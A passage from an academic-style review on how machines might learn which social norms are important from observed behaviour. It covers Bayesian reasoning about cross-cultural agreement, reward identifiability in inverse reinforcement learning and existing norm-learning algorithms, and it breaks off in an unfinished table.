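If nine out of ten societies accept it, the factor is about 40. If seven do, the factor is about 1/2, which slightly favours a local rule. If only five do, it is about 1/165. A few dissenting societies are therefore informative even when nearly all the others agree.

Experiments by Alisabeth Ayars and Shaun Nichols suggest that people treat broad agreement about a moral claim as evidence that it is true for everyone, and disagreement as evidence that it is true only relative to a group. Partington and colleagues think perceived consensus could also affect whether someone hears a command as advice or as a rule, but they leave that for later research.

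The calculation assumes that each society arrived at its rules independently. A hundred Awá villagers who prefer dark feathers are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred, because they learned the preference from one another and mock anyone who departs from it. Neighbouring societies also copy each other, so they are not fully independent either.

Children may need little evidence to conclude that a rule is local to a group. Partington and colleagues cite research in which children heard that one group eats berries of one colour and another group eats berries of a different colour. The children often decided that eating the wrong colour was not OK, so they had learned a rule for each group from a statement about what its members usually do.

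Agreement about a rule is evidence of how widely it applies, but only indirect evidence of whether it protects anyone. For example, the rule about which side of the road to drive on differs between countries, but following it saves lives.

### Learning how to punish

People who join a new group have to learn which acts break its norms and how its members respond to violations. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026), Élise Désilets and colleagues tested whether people who see how others react to some violations apply what they learn to different violations. They had 314 adults in Quebec read 17 short descriptions of someone breaking a norm, such as swearing at their child's daycare. Participants rated how inappropriate each act was and said whether they would do nothing, gossip about the person, avoid them or make a nasty remark.

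Next, participants saw 22 new violations and guessed how someone else had reacted to each one. After each guess, they learned the real answer. The researchers had chosen these answers so that 15 of the 22 were the same penalty, which was gossip for one group, avoidance for another and confrontation for the third. Finally, everyone went back to the original 17 violations.

Participants had learned something general, because they had never seen anybody react to those 17. In the group that had seen a lot of gossip, the estimated chance of choosing gossip for a typical violation rose from 2.55% to 5.97%, compared with a rise of only about one percentage point in each of the other two groups. The effects were smaller for the other penalties. The estimated chance of choosing avoidance rose from 1.24% to 2.66% among people who had mostly seen avoidance, and that of choosing confrontation rose from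 1.00% to 1.64% among those who had mostly seen confrontation. Each of these two increases was clearly larger than the increase in only one of the other two groups.

So the habit of punishing in a certain way carries over, but only a little, at least after one short online session. At the start, participants chose to do nothing 73% of the time, and doing nothing remained by far the most likely reaction. They were also only saying what they would do, and they might act differently if they met the person. Nearly all were well-educated white women from a region where people are fairly tolerant of norm violations.

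Watching others punish hardly changed the average ratings of how inappropriate the acts were in any group. Participants rated an act 0.23 points worse on a seven-point scale if they had switched from doing nothing to punishing it, but they may have switched because they had come to see it as worse. People generally seem able to pick up a group's way of punishing while keeping their own opinion of the violation.

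Köster and colleagues' explanation requires people to transfer what they learn from silly rules to important ones. Désilets and colleagues' results can't show whether people do this, because the researchers drew the violations for each stage at random from one list of 39 and didn't separate the harmful ones from the rest.

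## Which observations reveal how much a rule matters?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain why a machine should distinguish important rules from silly ones, but not how. The agents in their 2018 model always know which kind of rule applies, but a machine in a real village would have to work this out.

Watching the simulated group wouldn't alone show an observer which rules matter, because its punishers treat silly and important rules alike. If 60% of the members are punishers, the observer sees people obey either kind of rule 60% of the time. The observer never sees a punishment, because scofflaws break rules only in front of people who won't punish them.

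Seeing whether people obey and enforce a norm mostly helps observers infer whether it exists. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 Americans about a diner who leaves a tray on the table, a pedestrian who drops paper in the street, and onlookers who might object. Participants thought a norm was less likely to exist once they learned that someone had broken it, and more likely again if an onlooker then objected. The model that best matched their answers about litter lets a norm affect both what people want and what they do, and its predictions correlated with those answers at 0.93. But this model represents only whether a norm exists, not how much it matters.

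### What behaviour leaves open

An Awá man who uses dark feathers may like how they look, fear mockery, or find that they work better, perhaps because bright ones startle the game. Inverse reinforcement learning could fit his behaviour with a different reward for each explanation. Researchers call a reward partially identifiable when more than one reward would fit even unlimited data.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards various kinds of data fail to separate. One of these ambiguities is close to the difference between important and silly rules. Suppose that speeding past a school carries a 1% chance of hitting a child. One driver slows down because hitting a child would be a loss of 10 to her. Another doesn't think about children but dislikes breaking the speed limit,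 which is a loss of 0.1 to him each time. Since

$$0.01 \times 10 = 0.1,$$

the two drivers behave identically on this road, however long the machine watches. On a road where the chance is 5%, she would give up 0.5 to avoid speeding and he would still give up only 0.1.

A machine that learned the wrong reward would drive well near the first school and badly near the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large, because a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still assign any value to an action whose consequences differ in the new environment. The proof requires rewards that depend on what happens next, as the first driver's does. If the machine stays in the environment where it learned, the ambiguity is often harmless, because any reward that fits the data will usually lead to the same good behaviour.

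A rule can also look like a penalty. Suppose an outsider sees a family take exactly ten buckets of water a day. The village may limit each family to ten, or there may be no limit and an eleventh bucket isn't worth the walk to the well. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, someone who keeps within a limit behaves exactly like someone who faces no limit but incurs a suitable penalty, such as the effort of the walk. A heatwave would distinguish the two explanations, because a family following the rule would still take ten buckets, while a family with no rule would take more. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), algorithms that learn such limits generally avoid the problem by assuming that the reward is already known.

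All these results also assume that the machine knows how people turn what they want into what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which is whatever procedure, biases included, takes the person from the reward to their behaviour $\pi$:

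$$p(R) = \pi.$$

For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The man with dark feathers may want dark feathers and be good at getting what he wants, or he may want bright ones and reliably do the opposite of what would get them. He may also want nothing and have a planner that simply produces his actions. The machine could also assign him a reward of one point for each thing he does, which is the reward that makes it copy everything in the arrow example, including the smoke.

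Preferring the simplest explanation would not reliably lead the machine to the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. A program that produces the correct pair needs only a few more lines to compute the man's behaviour and build the explanation in which he wants nothing, so that explanation is never much longer than the correct one. Reversing both what he wants and how he pursues it also takes only a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, though they don't prove, that the correct pair is considerably longer than the empty ones because it has to describe people's many biases. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct pair is a single character.

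Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants. One might be that people are good at getting what they want in tasks they do every day. A machine could also start with assumptions about rules. *The Culture Within* (2026) uses a language model to label cultural norms with the values they express, and the researchers tell the model that greetings, dress rules and table manners often express none. This may be a sensible starting point, but it comes from the researchers, not from anything the model observed.

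Any assumption about how people choose that is simple enough to program will be partly wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate and don't mind risk, although psychologists have found otherwise. Such an algorithm would infer that a driver who speeds because she is impatient, and regrets it afterwards, cares little about children. Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will ever remove such errors completely, except perhaps in very narrow settings, so they study how much error an algorithm can tolerate.

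### Watching people when conditions change

The two drivers and the two families became distinguishable when their circumstances changed. Each new environment rules out some of the rewards that fitted the earlier ones. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) show that if the learner can choose how actions lead to outcomes, and the person always acts optimally, a few environments are enough to recover everything about the reward except its units and zero point.

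The feathers show how this would work. Suppose that a man uses whatever is nearest when he has no reason to choose.

| Why he uses dark feathers | In the village | Alone, making a hunting arrow | Alone, making an arrow he will never shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| He likes them | Dark | Dark | Dark |
| They work better | Dark | Dark | Either |
| He fears mockery | Dark | Either | Either |

Watching him only in the village would never show which of the three rows describes him. Watching him in all three situations would, as long as he acts sensibly on his motives. If the machine can't assume that he does, a man who uses bright feathers when he is alone may fear mockery, or may like dark feathers but get careless without company. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore warn that observing a person in more environments won't necessarily help when the person's rationality is unknown.

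Even a perfectly sensible man might not reveal whether his rule protects anybody. In the earlier notation, he gets $f$ from a better arrow, $h$ from doing things his usual way and $s$ from avoiding a penalty, and the effort is $e$. Let $w$ be how much he cares about the benefit to other people, $b$. He keeps the rule when

$$f + h + s + wb > e.$$

His behaviour depends only on the product $wb$. A man who cares a little about a large benefit ($w = 0.1$, $b = 10$) acts just like one who cares a lot about a small benefit ($w = 1$, $b = 1$).

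*Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) is much more optimistic, and concludes that a learner can recover the values behind a choice from the choice alone. But it is about social preferences, meaning how much people care about what others get, and researchers usually study these in games where they set the payoffs themselves. In such a game, the learner knows $b$ and has to find only $w$, whereas a machine in a village knows neither.

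A better approach is to watch the people who might benefit from a rule. Parents who hold their children's hands tightly beside a fast road reveal something about the harm speeding could do, even if the drivers are indifferent. The machine would in effect be applying inverse reinforcement learning to the potential victims. Their behaviour can also be ambiguous. A devout man may cross the street to avoid a bareheaded stranger, and the machine would have to infer that he is avoiding offence and not injury. Nor can the machine compare a parent's loss with a driver's inconvenience from behaviour alone, because the units of each person's reward are unknown.

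It is hard for an AI system to learn which rules matter by watching a stable community, because everyone's behaviour is a response to everyone else's and the system sees only one such arrangement. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the stag hunt as an example. If the system sees only hunters who pursue the stag together, some of the rewards that fit their behaviour would lead to strategic behaviour that is absent from the real game. The system may have to wait until something disturbs the arrangement to learn what keeps it stable.

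### Signals and how they mislead

*Harm after a violation* is the most direct evidence that a rule is important, but people seldom break well-enforced rules, and many violations hurt nobody. If speeding past a school injures someone once in 100,000 trips, a machine that watches 1,000 speeding cars has a 99% chance of seeing no injuries. Some harms also appear too late for an observer to connect them with the violation, as can happen with food taboos that have a hidden function. The machine may also overestimate a rule's importance when a violation is followed by tears, because the tears may come from the scolding. It should check whether violations leave people worse off even when nobody notices them.

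People can't keep every rule in an emergency, and which ones they keep presumably depends on both how much they value each rule and how much effort it takes. Suppose the reasons for following a dress code add up to 5 and following it takes 1 unit of effort, while the reasons for carrying water to a sick neighbour add up to 20 and carrying it takes 15. If an emergency doubles the effort, people still follow the dress code, since 5 is more than 2, but stop carrying the water, since 20 is less than 30. An AI system that ranked the two rules only by which one people dropped would wrongly put the dress code first, so it should compare rules that take similar effort.

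An emergency may also change the effect of following a rule. An ambulance driver exceeds the speed limit because a patient's life is at stake, even though the limit protects people. And people may stop following an important rule because everyone who would have punished them has fled.

*Severity of the penalty.* A rule with a harsh penalty isn't always important. The preschool teachers in Nucci and Turiel's study reacted about equally strongly to moral and conventional violations. Penalties may also depend on how easy it is to catch people. If breaking a rule saves someone 10 units and onlookers notice half of all violations, a penalty just above 20 will deter it. If they notice one in a hundred, the penalty has to exceed 1,000. A penalty may therefore be harsh only because violations are hard to detect. It can also reflect what a powerful person cares about, as with a rule against insulting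 a chief.

*What people do when nobody is watching.* Someone who keeps a rule in private isn't doing it to avoid a penalty, so $s$ is zero, but they may still be acting from habit, taste, usefulness or concern for others. A man who believes that spirits see his arrows may not even think he is alone. Private rule-breaking is no easier to interpret. People steal in secret because theft pays well and others punish it, even though the rule against it is important. A driver may ignore a red light on an empty road because there is nobody there to protect. A machine also can't observe people without watching them itself, and if they know about the camera, they may behave as they would in front of a neighbour.

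The reasons people give for following a rule can distinguish between motives that lead to the same behaviour. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models of people's preferences capture what someone chose but not why. A visitor who sees people bow might think they like bowing, whereas they understand it as a way of showing respect. But a group can lose the original reason for a rule or invent a new one, as in the experiments with purple berries. People's accounts of their own values can also change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, according to research cited by Armstrong and Mindermann.

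An AI system may learn more by testing the reason people give for a rule than by accepting it. If people say they don't eat certain berries because the berries are poisonous, the system can have them analysed. If they say that eating the berries would offend an ancestor, the system can't test that, but it has learned that breaking the rule would upset people.

One of Turiel's questions is whether an authority can lift the rule, and an observer sometimes sees it answered in practice. When a head teacher announces a pyjama day, the penalty for wearing pyjamas disappears for everyone at once. If the children come in pyjamas and nobody is worse off, the rule probably wasn't protecting anyone. Permission alone would be a poor guide, because authorities can also lift rules that do protect people. For example, a government could abolish a limit on lead in drinking water, but the lead would be just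 as harmful as before.

Finding a rule in several unrelated groups is some evidence that it is important, though coordination conventions and very broadly described rules are exceptions. Groups may also share a rule because they inherited it from the same source.

### Combining two signals

None of these signals is reliable alone, but a machine can combine them using Bayes' rule. It starts with the odds that a rule is important rather than silly. For each observation, it multiplies those odds by the probability of that observation if the rule is important, divided by its probability if the rule is silly. The figures below are invented.

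Suppose the machine starts with even odds. It visits four other groups and finds the rule in three of them. As before, an important rule has a 0.95 chance of holding in any given group and a silly rule has a 0.15 chance. The odds become

$$\frac{0.95^3 \times 0.05}{0.15^3 \times 0.85} \approx 14.9.$$

Then there is a flood, and people stop following the rule. Suppose the chance of a rule lapsing in such an emergency is 0.1 if it is important and 0.6 if it is silly. The lapse divides the odds that the rule is important by 6, which leaves about 2.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.71.

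Now suppose the machine learns that all four groups descend from one village that had the rule. Three of them may have kept it only because children copy their parents. If the machine counts the four groups as one observation, the odds before the flood are 0.95/0.15, or about 6.3. After the flood they fall to 1.06, a probability of 0.51, which is close to the starting value.

It matters a great deal which groups are related.

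| How the machine counts the groups | Odds before the flood | Odds after the flood | Probability that the rule is important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent groups, three with the rule | 14.9 | 2.49 | 0.71 |
| One family of groups, counted as one sighting | 6.3 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Three related groups with the rule, and an unrelated one without it | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the last row, the three related groups together count as one observation, while the group without the rule counts as a full observation by itself. Important rules are almost never missing under these figures, so one independent group without the rule outweighs a set of related groups with it.

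Counting a family as one sighting is probably too strict if its members separated long ago. A rule that has survived for centuries in places with different climates and neighbours has had many chances to disappear. The machine could give such a family more weight than one group but less than four. It would need rough estimates of when the groups separated and how much contact they have had since, which might come from their languages or historical records. By the same reasoning, the group that dropped the rule also provides some evidence, which is not included in the figure of 0.51.

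The answer also depends heavily on the chances assigned to each observation, and the cross-cultural data suggest that 0.95 and 0.15 are too far apart. If the chances were 0.8 and 0.6, finding the rule in three of four independent groups would multiply the odds by only about 1.2. The lapse could also be weaker evidence. If the police had left before the flood, an important rule might have a 0.4 chance of lapsing instead of 0.1. The lapse would then divide the odds by 1.5, and with the original figures for the groups, the probability that the rule is important would be 0.91.

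Multiplying the two factors assumes that the observations are independent for a given kind of rule, which may not be true. For example, a rule that takes very little effort to follow may spread easily between groups and also survive a flood, whether or not it protects anyone.

The machine can act without being certain that a rule is important. Suppose, as before, that breaking an important rule does 10 units of harm and breaking a silly one does 1. Breaking a rule that has a 0.51 chance of being important then does 5.6 units of harm on average, and at a probability of 0.71 it does 7.4. If keeping the rule takes 2 units of effort, the machine should keep it in either case. More evidence would be worth collecting only if it might bring the probability below about 0.11.

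The machine still has to learn how often important rules lapse in floods. To do so, it needs either a set of rules that somebody has already sorted into important and silly, or some direct measure of who got hurt. Whoever sorts the rules makes the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of observation can replace.

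## What do existing norm-learning algorithms infer, and what do they leave out?

Most norm-learning algorithms infer which rules a group follows, and a few also infer how much people will give up to follow each one. The algorithms in this section don't infer who benefits from the rules.

### Shared rules and personal desires

Someone who returns a tray in a cafeteria may want to do it or may be following a rule. Tan and Ong propose that people separate the two by assuming that norms apply to everyone in a place, while desires differ from person to person. If ten strangers all return their trays, a shared rule is therefore a more likely explanation than ten people who each happen to want to.

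Their models have an actor, who can keep or break a possible norm, and a judge, who can object if the actor breaks it. The norm either exists or doesn't, and each character either wants a particular outcome or doesn't. The three main models differ in how a norm affects behaviour.

- In the fully connected model, a norm changes what people want and also affects their actions directly, for instance because they expect a scolding.
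- In the joint effect model, norms and desires both affect actions, but norms don't change desires. A diner can want to leave her tray and return it out of duty.
- In the desire mediation model, a norm affects actions only by changing what people want.

Tan and Ong also tested two cut-down models, one with only desires and one with only the norm.

Each participant in their experiment read both stories, about the tray and the litter, and answered one of five sets of questions about each. Answers to four of the sets supplied the probabilities the models needed, such as how likely a diner is to return her tray when she would rather leave it. For the fifth, participants inferred norms and desires from what the characters did, and the researchers compared these answers with the models' predictions. Only about 50 people answered the fifth set for each story.

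| Model | Correlation, tray | Correlation, litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norm only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

For the tray, the full model did no better than desires alone and worse than both of the simpler models that include a norm. The models differ more clearly on the litter story. When a pedestrian drops paper, the desire mediation model explains this mainly by his desire to drop it, so its estimate of the probability that a norm exists stays higher than the participants' estimates. The full model's estimate is closer to theirs.

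Tan and Ong prefer the full model, but its average correlation over the two stories is only slightly higher than the joint effect model's (0.939 against 0.931). The other questions give better evidence for the full model, because participants thought that a norm would change what people want, and also what they do even if their desires stayed the same.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how people learn an unfamiliar rule, because many participants were already sure the norm existed before they saw anyone act. Tan and Ong suggest repeating the test in a more alien setting, where people have no idea what the norms might be.

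### Learning rules from apparent sacrifices

Tan later used the idea of shared norms to build artificial learners. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) put these learners in a simulated world of apple orchards beside a river. An agent earns 1 point for eating an apple and loses 0.01 for each action. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Each agent has its own land and looks like a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian".

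An agent that walks past an apple it could easily have taken seems to be acting against its own interest. The learner treats this as evidence of a rule and searches a list of candidate rules, which are either prohibitions or obligations. A prohibition specifies a kind of action and a result it mustn't have, such as moving onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Oldenburg and Tan generated 68 candidates by combining conditions like these. Some are sensible, but others are as odd as "don't move while facing east".

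Agents that believe in a rule lose something by breaking it. In slightly simplified form, the norm-augmented reward for an action is

$$R' = R - \sum_r P_r C_r V_r.$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward, $P_r$ is the agent's confidence that rule $r$ exists, and $C_r$ is the penalty for breaking it. $V_r$ is 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that is 80% sure of a rule with a penalty of 1 counts breaking it as a loss of 0.8. The newcomers in the first experiment simplified this by ignoring a rule until they were 95% sure of it and then treating it as certain.

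The learner updates its confidence in each rule separately, using Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a confidence of 0.05 that people mustn't take apples from a neighbour's land, which is the starting value Oldenburg and Tan used. The other figures here are invented. Someone who comes across a neighbour's apple has a 0.9 chance of leaving it if the rule exists, and a 0.2 chance if it doesn't. After the learner sees one person leave an apple, its confidence is

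$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.2} \approx 0.19.$$

A second sighting raises the learner's confidence to 0.52, a third to 0.83 and a fourth to 0.96, which is enough for it to start following the rule. If the fourth person takes the apple instead, confidence falls from 0.83 to 0.37.

The learner would become just as confident in a silly rule. If people passed up apples equally often because they were facing east, its belief in a rule about facing east would follow the same path from 0.05 to 0.96.

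Updating each rule separately makes the computation manageable, because 68 candidates can form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ different sets. But it lets one piece of evidence support several rules. Perhaps people leave the neighbour's apples because they mustn't walk on his land. With the same figures for this second rule, three sightings raise both to 0.83. Multiplying these gives a 68% chance that both exist. A learner that considered the rules together would account for the fact that either one explains the sightings. It would give each rule a probability of 0.47, with a 91% chance that at least one exists and a 2% chance that both do.

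### What newcomers learned, and what groups forgot

In the first experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents for 300 steps. When all five of the experienced agents' rules were in force, the newcomer correctly identified 83% of them on average, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. These averages suggest that it believed in about thirteen rules, roughly nine of them false. As it watched longer, it found more of the real rules, but a smaller share of its beliefs were correct. A quarter of the way through, it had found only 25% of the real rules, and 47% of its beliefs were correct.

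Some of these mistakes are minor. If a cleaner must act when the river is 30% dirty, also believing that it must act at 40% is redundant but does little harm. Other false rules came from coincidences. The river never got more than 55% dirty because agents kept cleaning it, so nobody moved while it was dirtier than that, and some newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden.

The newcomer also missed a real duty, which was that the farmer had to pay the cleaner in apples. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to do this, and the newcomer's confidence in the rule averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan think the newcomer often mistook a rule that was hard to keep for one that didn't exist. A learner of this kind could easily miss demanding duties to other people while learning trivial prohibitions that anyone can keep.

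Oldenburg and Tan then tested whether rules survive as newcomers replace group members who die. The group had six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the rules at the start. A rule against eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600. A newborn cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. Agents also reconsidered every ten steps which uncertain rules to follow, so they often abandoned a job halfway and gave others less to observe.

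The rules that survived seem to have lasted because they were easy to learn, and they weren't the most useful ones. When Oldenburg and Tan compared different sets of rules, cleaning the river made a large difference to the harvest, while bans on picking apples in sparse patches made little.

A group of three agents that started with no firm beliefs also developed shared rules by watching each other and trying out possible rules, although the experiment had no penalties. Many of these rules were silly, such as "Don't move while facing east", which apparently emerged in six of thirteen runs. (The published table gives 0.46%, which is presumably a proportion of 0.46.) Oldenburg and Tan suggest that the built-in disincentive to break rules helped such norms to last.

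### The same cost for every rule

The formula for the norm-augmented reward allows each rule to have its own violation cost, $C_r$. But the designer sets these costs and nothing the agent observes changes them, so agents can learn which rules exist but not how much each one matters. In the experiments, an agent lost 1 point for breaking any prohibition, the same as the value of an apple.

An apple is worth 0.99 points after the deduction for taking an action, so a 1-point penalty for breaking a rule is just enough to stop an agent that is certain of the rule. If an apple were worth 2 points, the agent would be as willing to steal one from a neighbour as to pick one while facing east, which is the mistake of cutting back on all rules equally. The agent also gets 1 point for fulfilling any obligation and handles obligations in the order they arise, so it can fulfil a trivial one before an urgent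 one.

The fixed cost also affects which rules the learner infers, because the learner uses the same cost to predict what other people will do. If villagers care about a rule but often break it to get an apple, the learner may conclude that the rule doesn't exist. The learner also cannot represent that people would go hungry to keep one rule but would break another for two apples.

Oldenburg and Tan recognise that people think about what a norm is for and decide when following it makes sense, which their agents cannot do.

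### Learning from public penalties

The agents in the apple world never punished each other, so the learner could only watch what they did. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents on penalties instead. They suggest that a community could share a record of penalties even if its members kept their goals private. Self-driving cars, for instance, could learn a city's driving customs from a database of honking.

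Each agent has a classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would punish the agent in view in a given situation. When an agent has the chance to zap another, the classifier counts zapping as disapproval and not zapping as approval. An agent then gets a bonus for zapping another agent if its classifier predicts that the group would probably punish that agent's behaviour, and loses points for zapping any other agent. In the main experiments, the loss was twice the bonus.

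One test used a game with red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it occupies, so everyone gains if the group concentrates on one. But half the agents get double points for red berries and the other half for green, and all of them prefer eating to planting. Across 20 runs, groups with the classifier were better at settling on a colour, and their most common colour filled more than half the field on average. They also earned more in total, even after penalties.

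Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue berries early on and zap those who don't, the classifier learns to approve of blue, and the group gets stuck with it. The rule is still important by the payoff test, because an agent that plants red instead slows the growth of everyone else's blue berries. But the group would have done better with another colour, just as the hunters who all chase hares would have done better hunting stags together. The classifier can't detect this because it predicts only whether the group will punish something.

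Vinitsky and colleagues' algorithm can't distinguish a serious violation from a minor one either. It records only whether a penalty occurred, and the bonus for punishing is the same for every offence. They could train it to predict how harsh a penalty will be, but harshness is an unreliable guide to whether a rule protects anyone.

The classifier predicted penalties accurately, but it may not be learning rules. Agents zap each other to get at berries as well as to punish, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the classifier first learned a pattern like zapping anyone who might compete for a berry. A machine that learned from honking could likewise classify impatient honks as disapproval.

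Successful enforcement also leaves fewer violations to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop the classifier from learning after 50 million steps. When they let it continue in a second game, in which agents clean up pollution, the group's earnings rose and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that agents stopped breaking the rule, so the classifier got no new examples of violations and could no longer recognise them. Agents that learned only from penalties they had seen themselves did worse than those with access to all penalties, but still better than agents without a classifier. A machine in a village would also have to learn only from the penalties it saw, unless its neighbours told it about the rest.

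Oldenburg and Tan point out that their method needs hundreds of steps of experience rather than millions. This comparison overstates their method's advantage, because their learner starts with a list of candidate rules and a reasonably accurate model of its world. Agents with the classifier also have to learn how to see, move and zap.

### Inferring what people must not do

A third approach infers what is forbidden by comparing what people do with what they would be expected to do if they were free to pursue their goal in any way. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) assumes a known reward, such as one for reaching a destination quickly. The algorithm predicts which routes people would take if nothing were forbidden. It then finds the ban that would rule out as many of these predicted routes as possible without ruling out any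 route that people actually took, and repeats the process until another ban would hardly improve the predictions.

Suppose that, without a ban, 60% of people would cut across a lawn, 30% would use the pavement and 10% would go the long way round. Twenty people walk by, and none of them crosses the lawn. If a ban rules out the lawn, the other two routes share all the probability instead of 40% of it, so each observed choice is $1/0.4 = 2.5$ times as likely as it would be without the ban. All twenty choices together are $2.5^{20}$, or about 90 million, times as likely.

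The method requires every demonstration to obey the rule, so if a twenty-first person crosses the lawn, it has to reject the ban completely. Someone could remove the rule-breakers from the data first, but only if they already knew the rule.

Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the volunteers' reward by observing people cross the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but also marked as forbidden three squares that weren't part of it. A machine in a village would have trouble getting a similar baseline, because it would have to watch people who weren't yet subject to the village's rules.

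The method also misses bans on things that people wouldn't do anyway. In a simulated grid, moving diagonally up and to the left was forbidden, but the algorithm didn't identify this rule because the move took agents away from their goal. The same could happen with very important rules. If most people have no wish to kill their neighbours, a week without a murder would be likely even if murder were allowed, so it gives the algorithm little evidence of a ban.

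Scobee and Sastry's model also doesn't distinguish rules from physical limits. In their example, a car never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour because of a speed limit, and never accelerates beyond a certain rate because its engine can't. The model treats both as constraints. It treats all constraints as absolute, so a machine that had to break one of two rules would have no basis for choosing between them.

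Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, drop the assumptions that the reward is known and that everyone wants the same thing. Like Tan and Ong, they treat constraints as shared and preferences as personal. Their algorithm groups unlabelled routes by the walkers' preferences, and adds a constraint only if it makes the routes as a whole more likely. In a small grid world, one type of walker liked grass and the other liked rocks, but neither could enter water. After 20 routes, the algorithm had learned that water was forbidden and which terrain each type preferred.

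It also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them. The test was fairly easy, because both types of walker disliked water as well as being unable to enter it. Separating the two types hardly improved the search for constraints. Over 50 repetitions, an algorithm that assumed a single type found 93.5% of the forbidden squares, compared with 95.5% for one that allowed for two. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles only absolute constraints, which excludes rules such as a speed limit that drivers usually respect but sometimes break.

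### Algorithms that learn a weight

Other methods allow for occasional violations. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that infers limits people keep to on average, though it again must be given the reward. The method could therefore still infer a limit that a driver briefly exceeded. But a limit on how often people break a rule doesn't measure how bad it is to break it.

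Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) come closer to such a measure in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*. They give each constraint a penalty "proportional to the gravity of its violation", because they want machines to handle cases such as a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Their algorithm infers the penalty from what people give up to avoid breaking the rule.

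In Glazier and colleagues' grid world, each ordinary step deducts 4 points. If someone takes three extra steps to avoid a square, the penalty for entering it is probably at least 12. If nobody ever needs a longer detour, the method can't distinguish a penalty of 13 from one of 1,000. They also set every penalty to 50 in the grids they generated for their experiments. So although the method can in principle learn that one rule matters more than another, those experiments don't test whether it does.

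The 2024 paper *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* includes rules that differ in importance. Its agent moves across a plane with two forbidden regions, and entering the red one is far worse than entering the orange one. The algorithm infers a separate penalty for each region from demonstrations already sorted into good, bad and very bad. Whoever sorted them had already decided that entering the red region was worse, so the algorithm is given much of what it is meant to infer.

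An algorithm can also learn how people rank their rules without such labels. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), a planning algorithm chooses between conflicting norms, but the designer must supply the norms and their weights. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz learn the weights from demonstrations instead. According to *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, the algorithm takes a list of norms and looks for the weights that best explain how people behave. For example, if people who are late for an appointment run through a quiet zone, it would give keeping appointments more weight than staying quiet.

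This supplies the weight that Oldenburg and Tan's system lacks, at least when the norms are known and people have to choose between them. But the weight people give a rule can differ from the good the rule does. For example, frightened villagers would rather break a promise than insult the chief.

### What learning the missing weight might take

For each rule, a learner would need to estimate both how much people will give up to follow it and how much others lose when someone breaks it. The following sketch uses invented figures and isn't a method from any of these papers.

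The first number is the violation cost, $C$. Suppose that someone who would gain $g$ by breaking a rule keeps it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,g - C}}.$$

The learner has to determine whether $C$ is 1 or 5. If people have nothing to gain by breaking the rule, they keep it 73% of the time when $C$ is 1 and 99% of the time when $C$ is 5, so seeing someone keep it raises the odds that $C$ is 5 by a factor of only 1.4. If they would gain 3 points by breaking it, they keep it 12% and 88% of the time, and seeing someone keep it raises the odds by a factor of 7.4. The learner should therefore focus mostly on people who face strong temptation.

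However, $C$ combines habit, fear of punishment and concern for others. To find the direct benefit to other people, $b$, the learner has to look at what happens to them. In the apple world, it could compare a neighbour's harvest when others follow a rule with their harvest when someone breaks it.

| Rule | Cost inferred from behaviour, $C$ | Neighbour's harvest if others keep it | Neighbour's harvest if someone breaks it | Estimated benefit, $b$ |
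|---|---|---|---|---|
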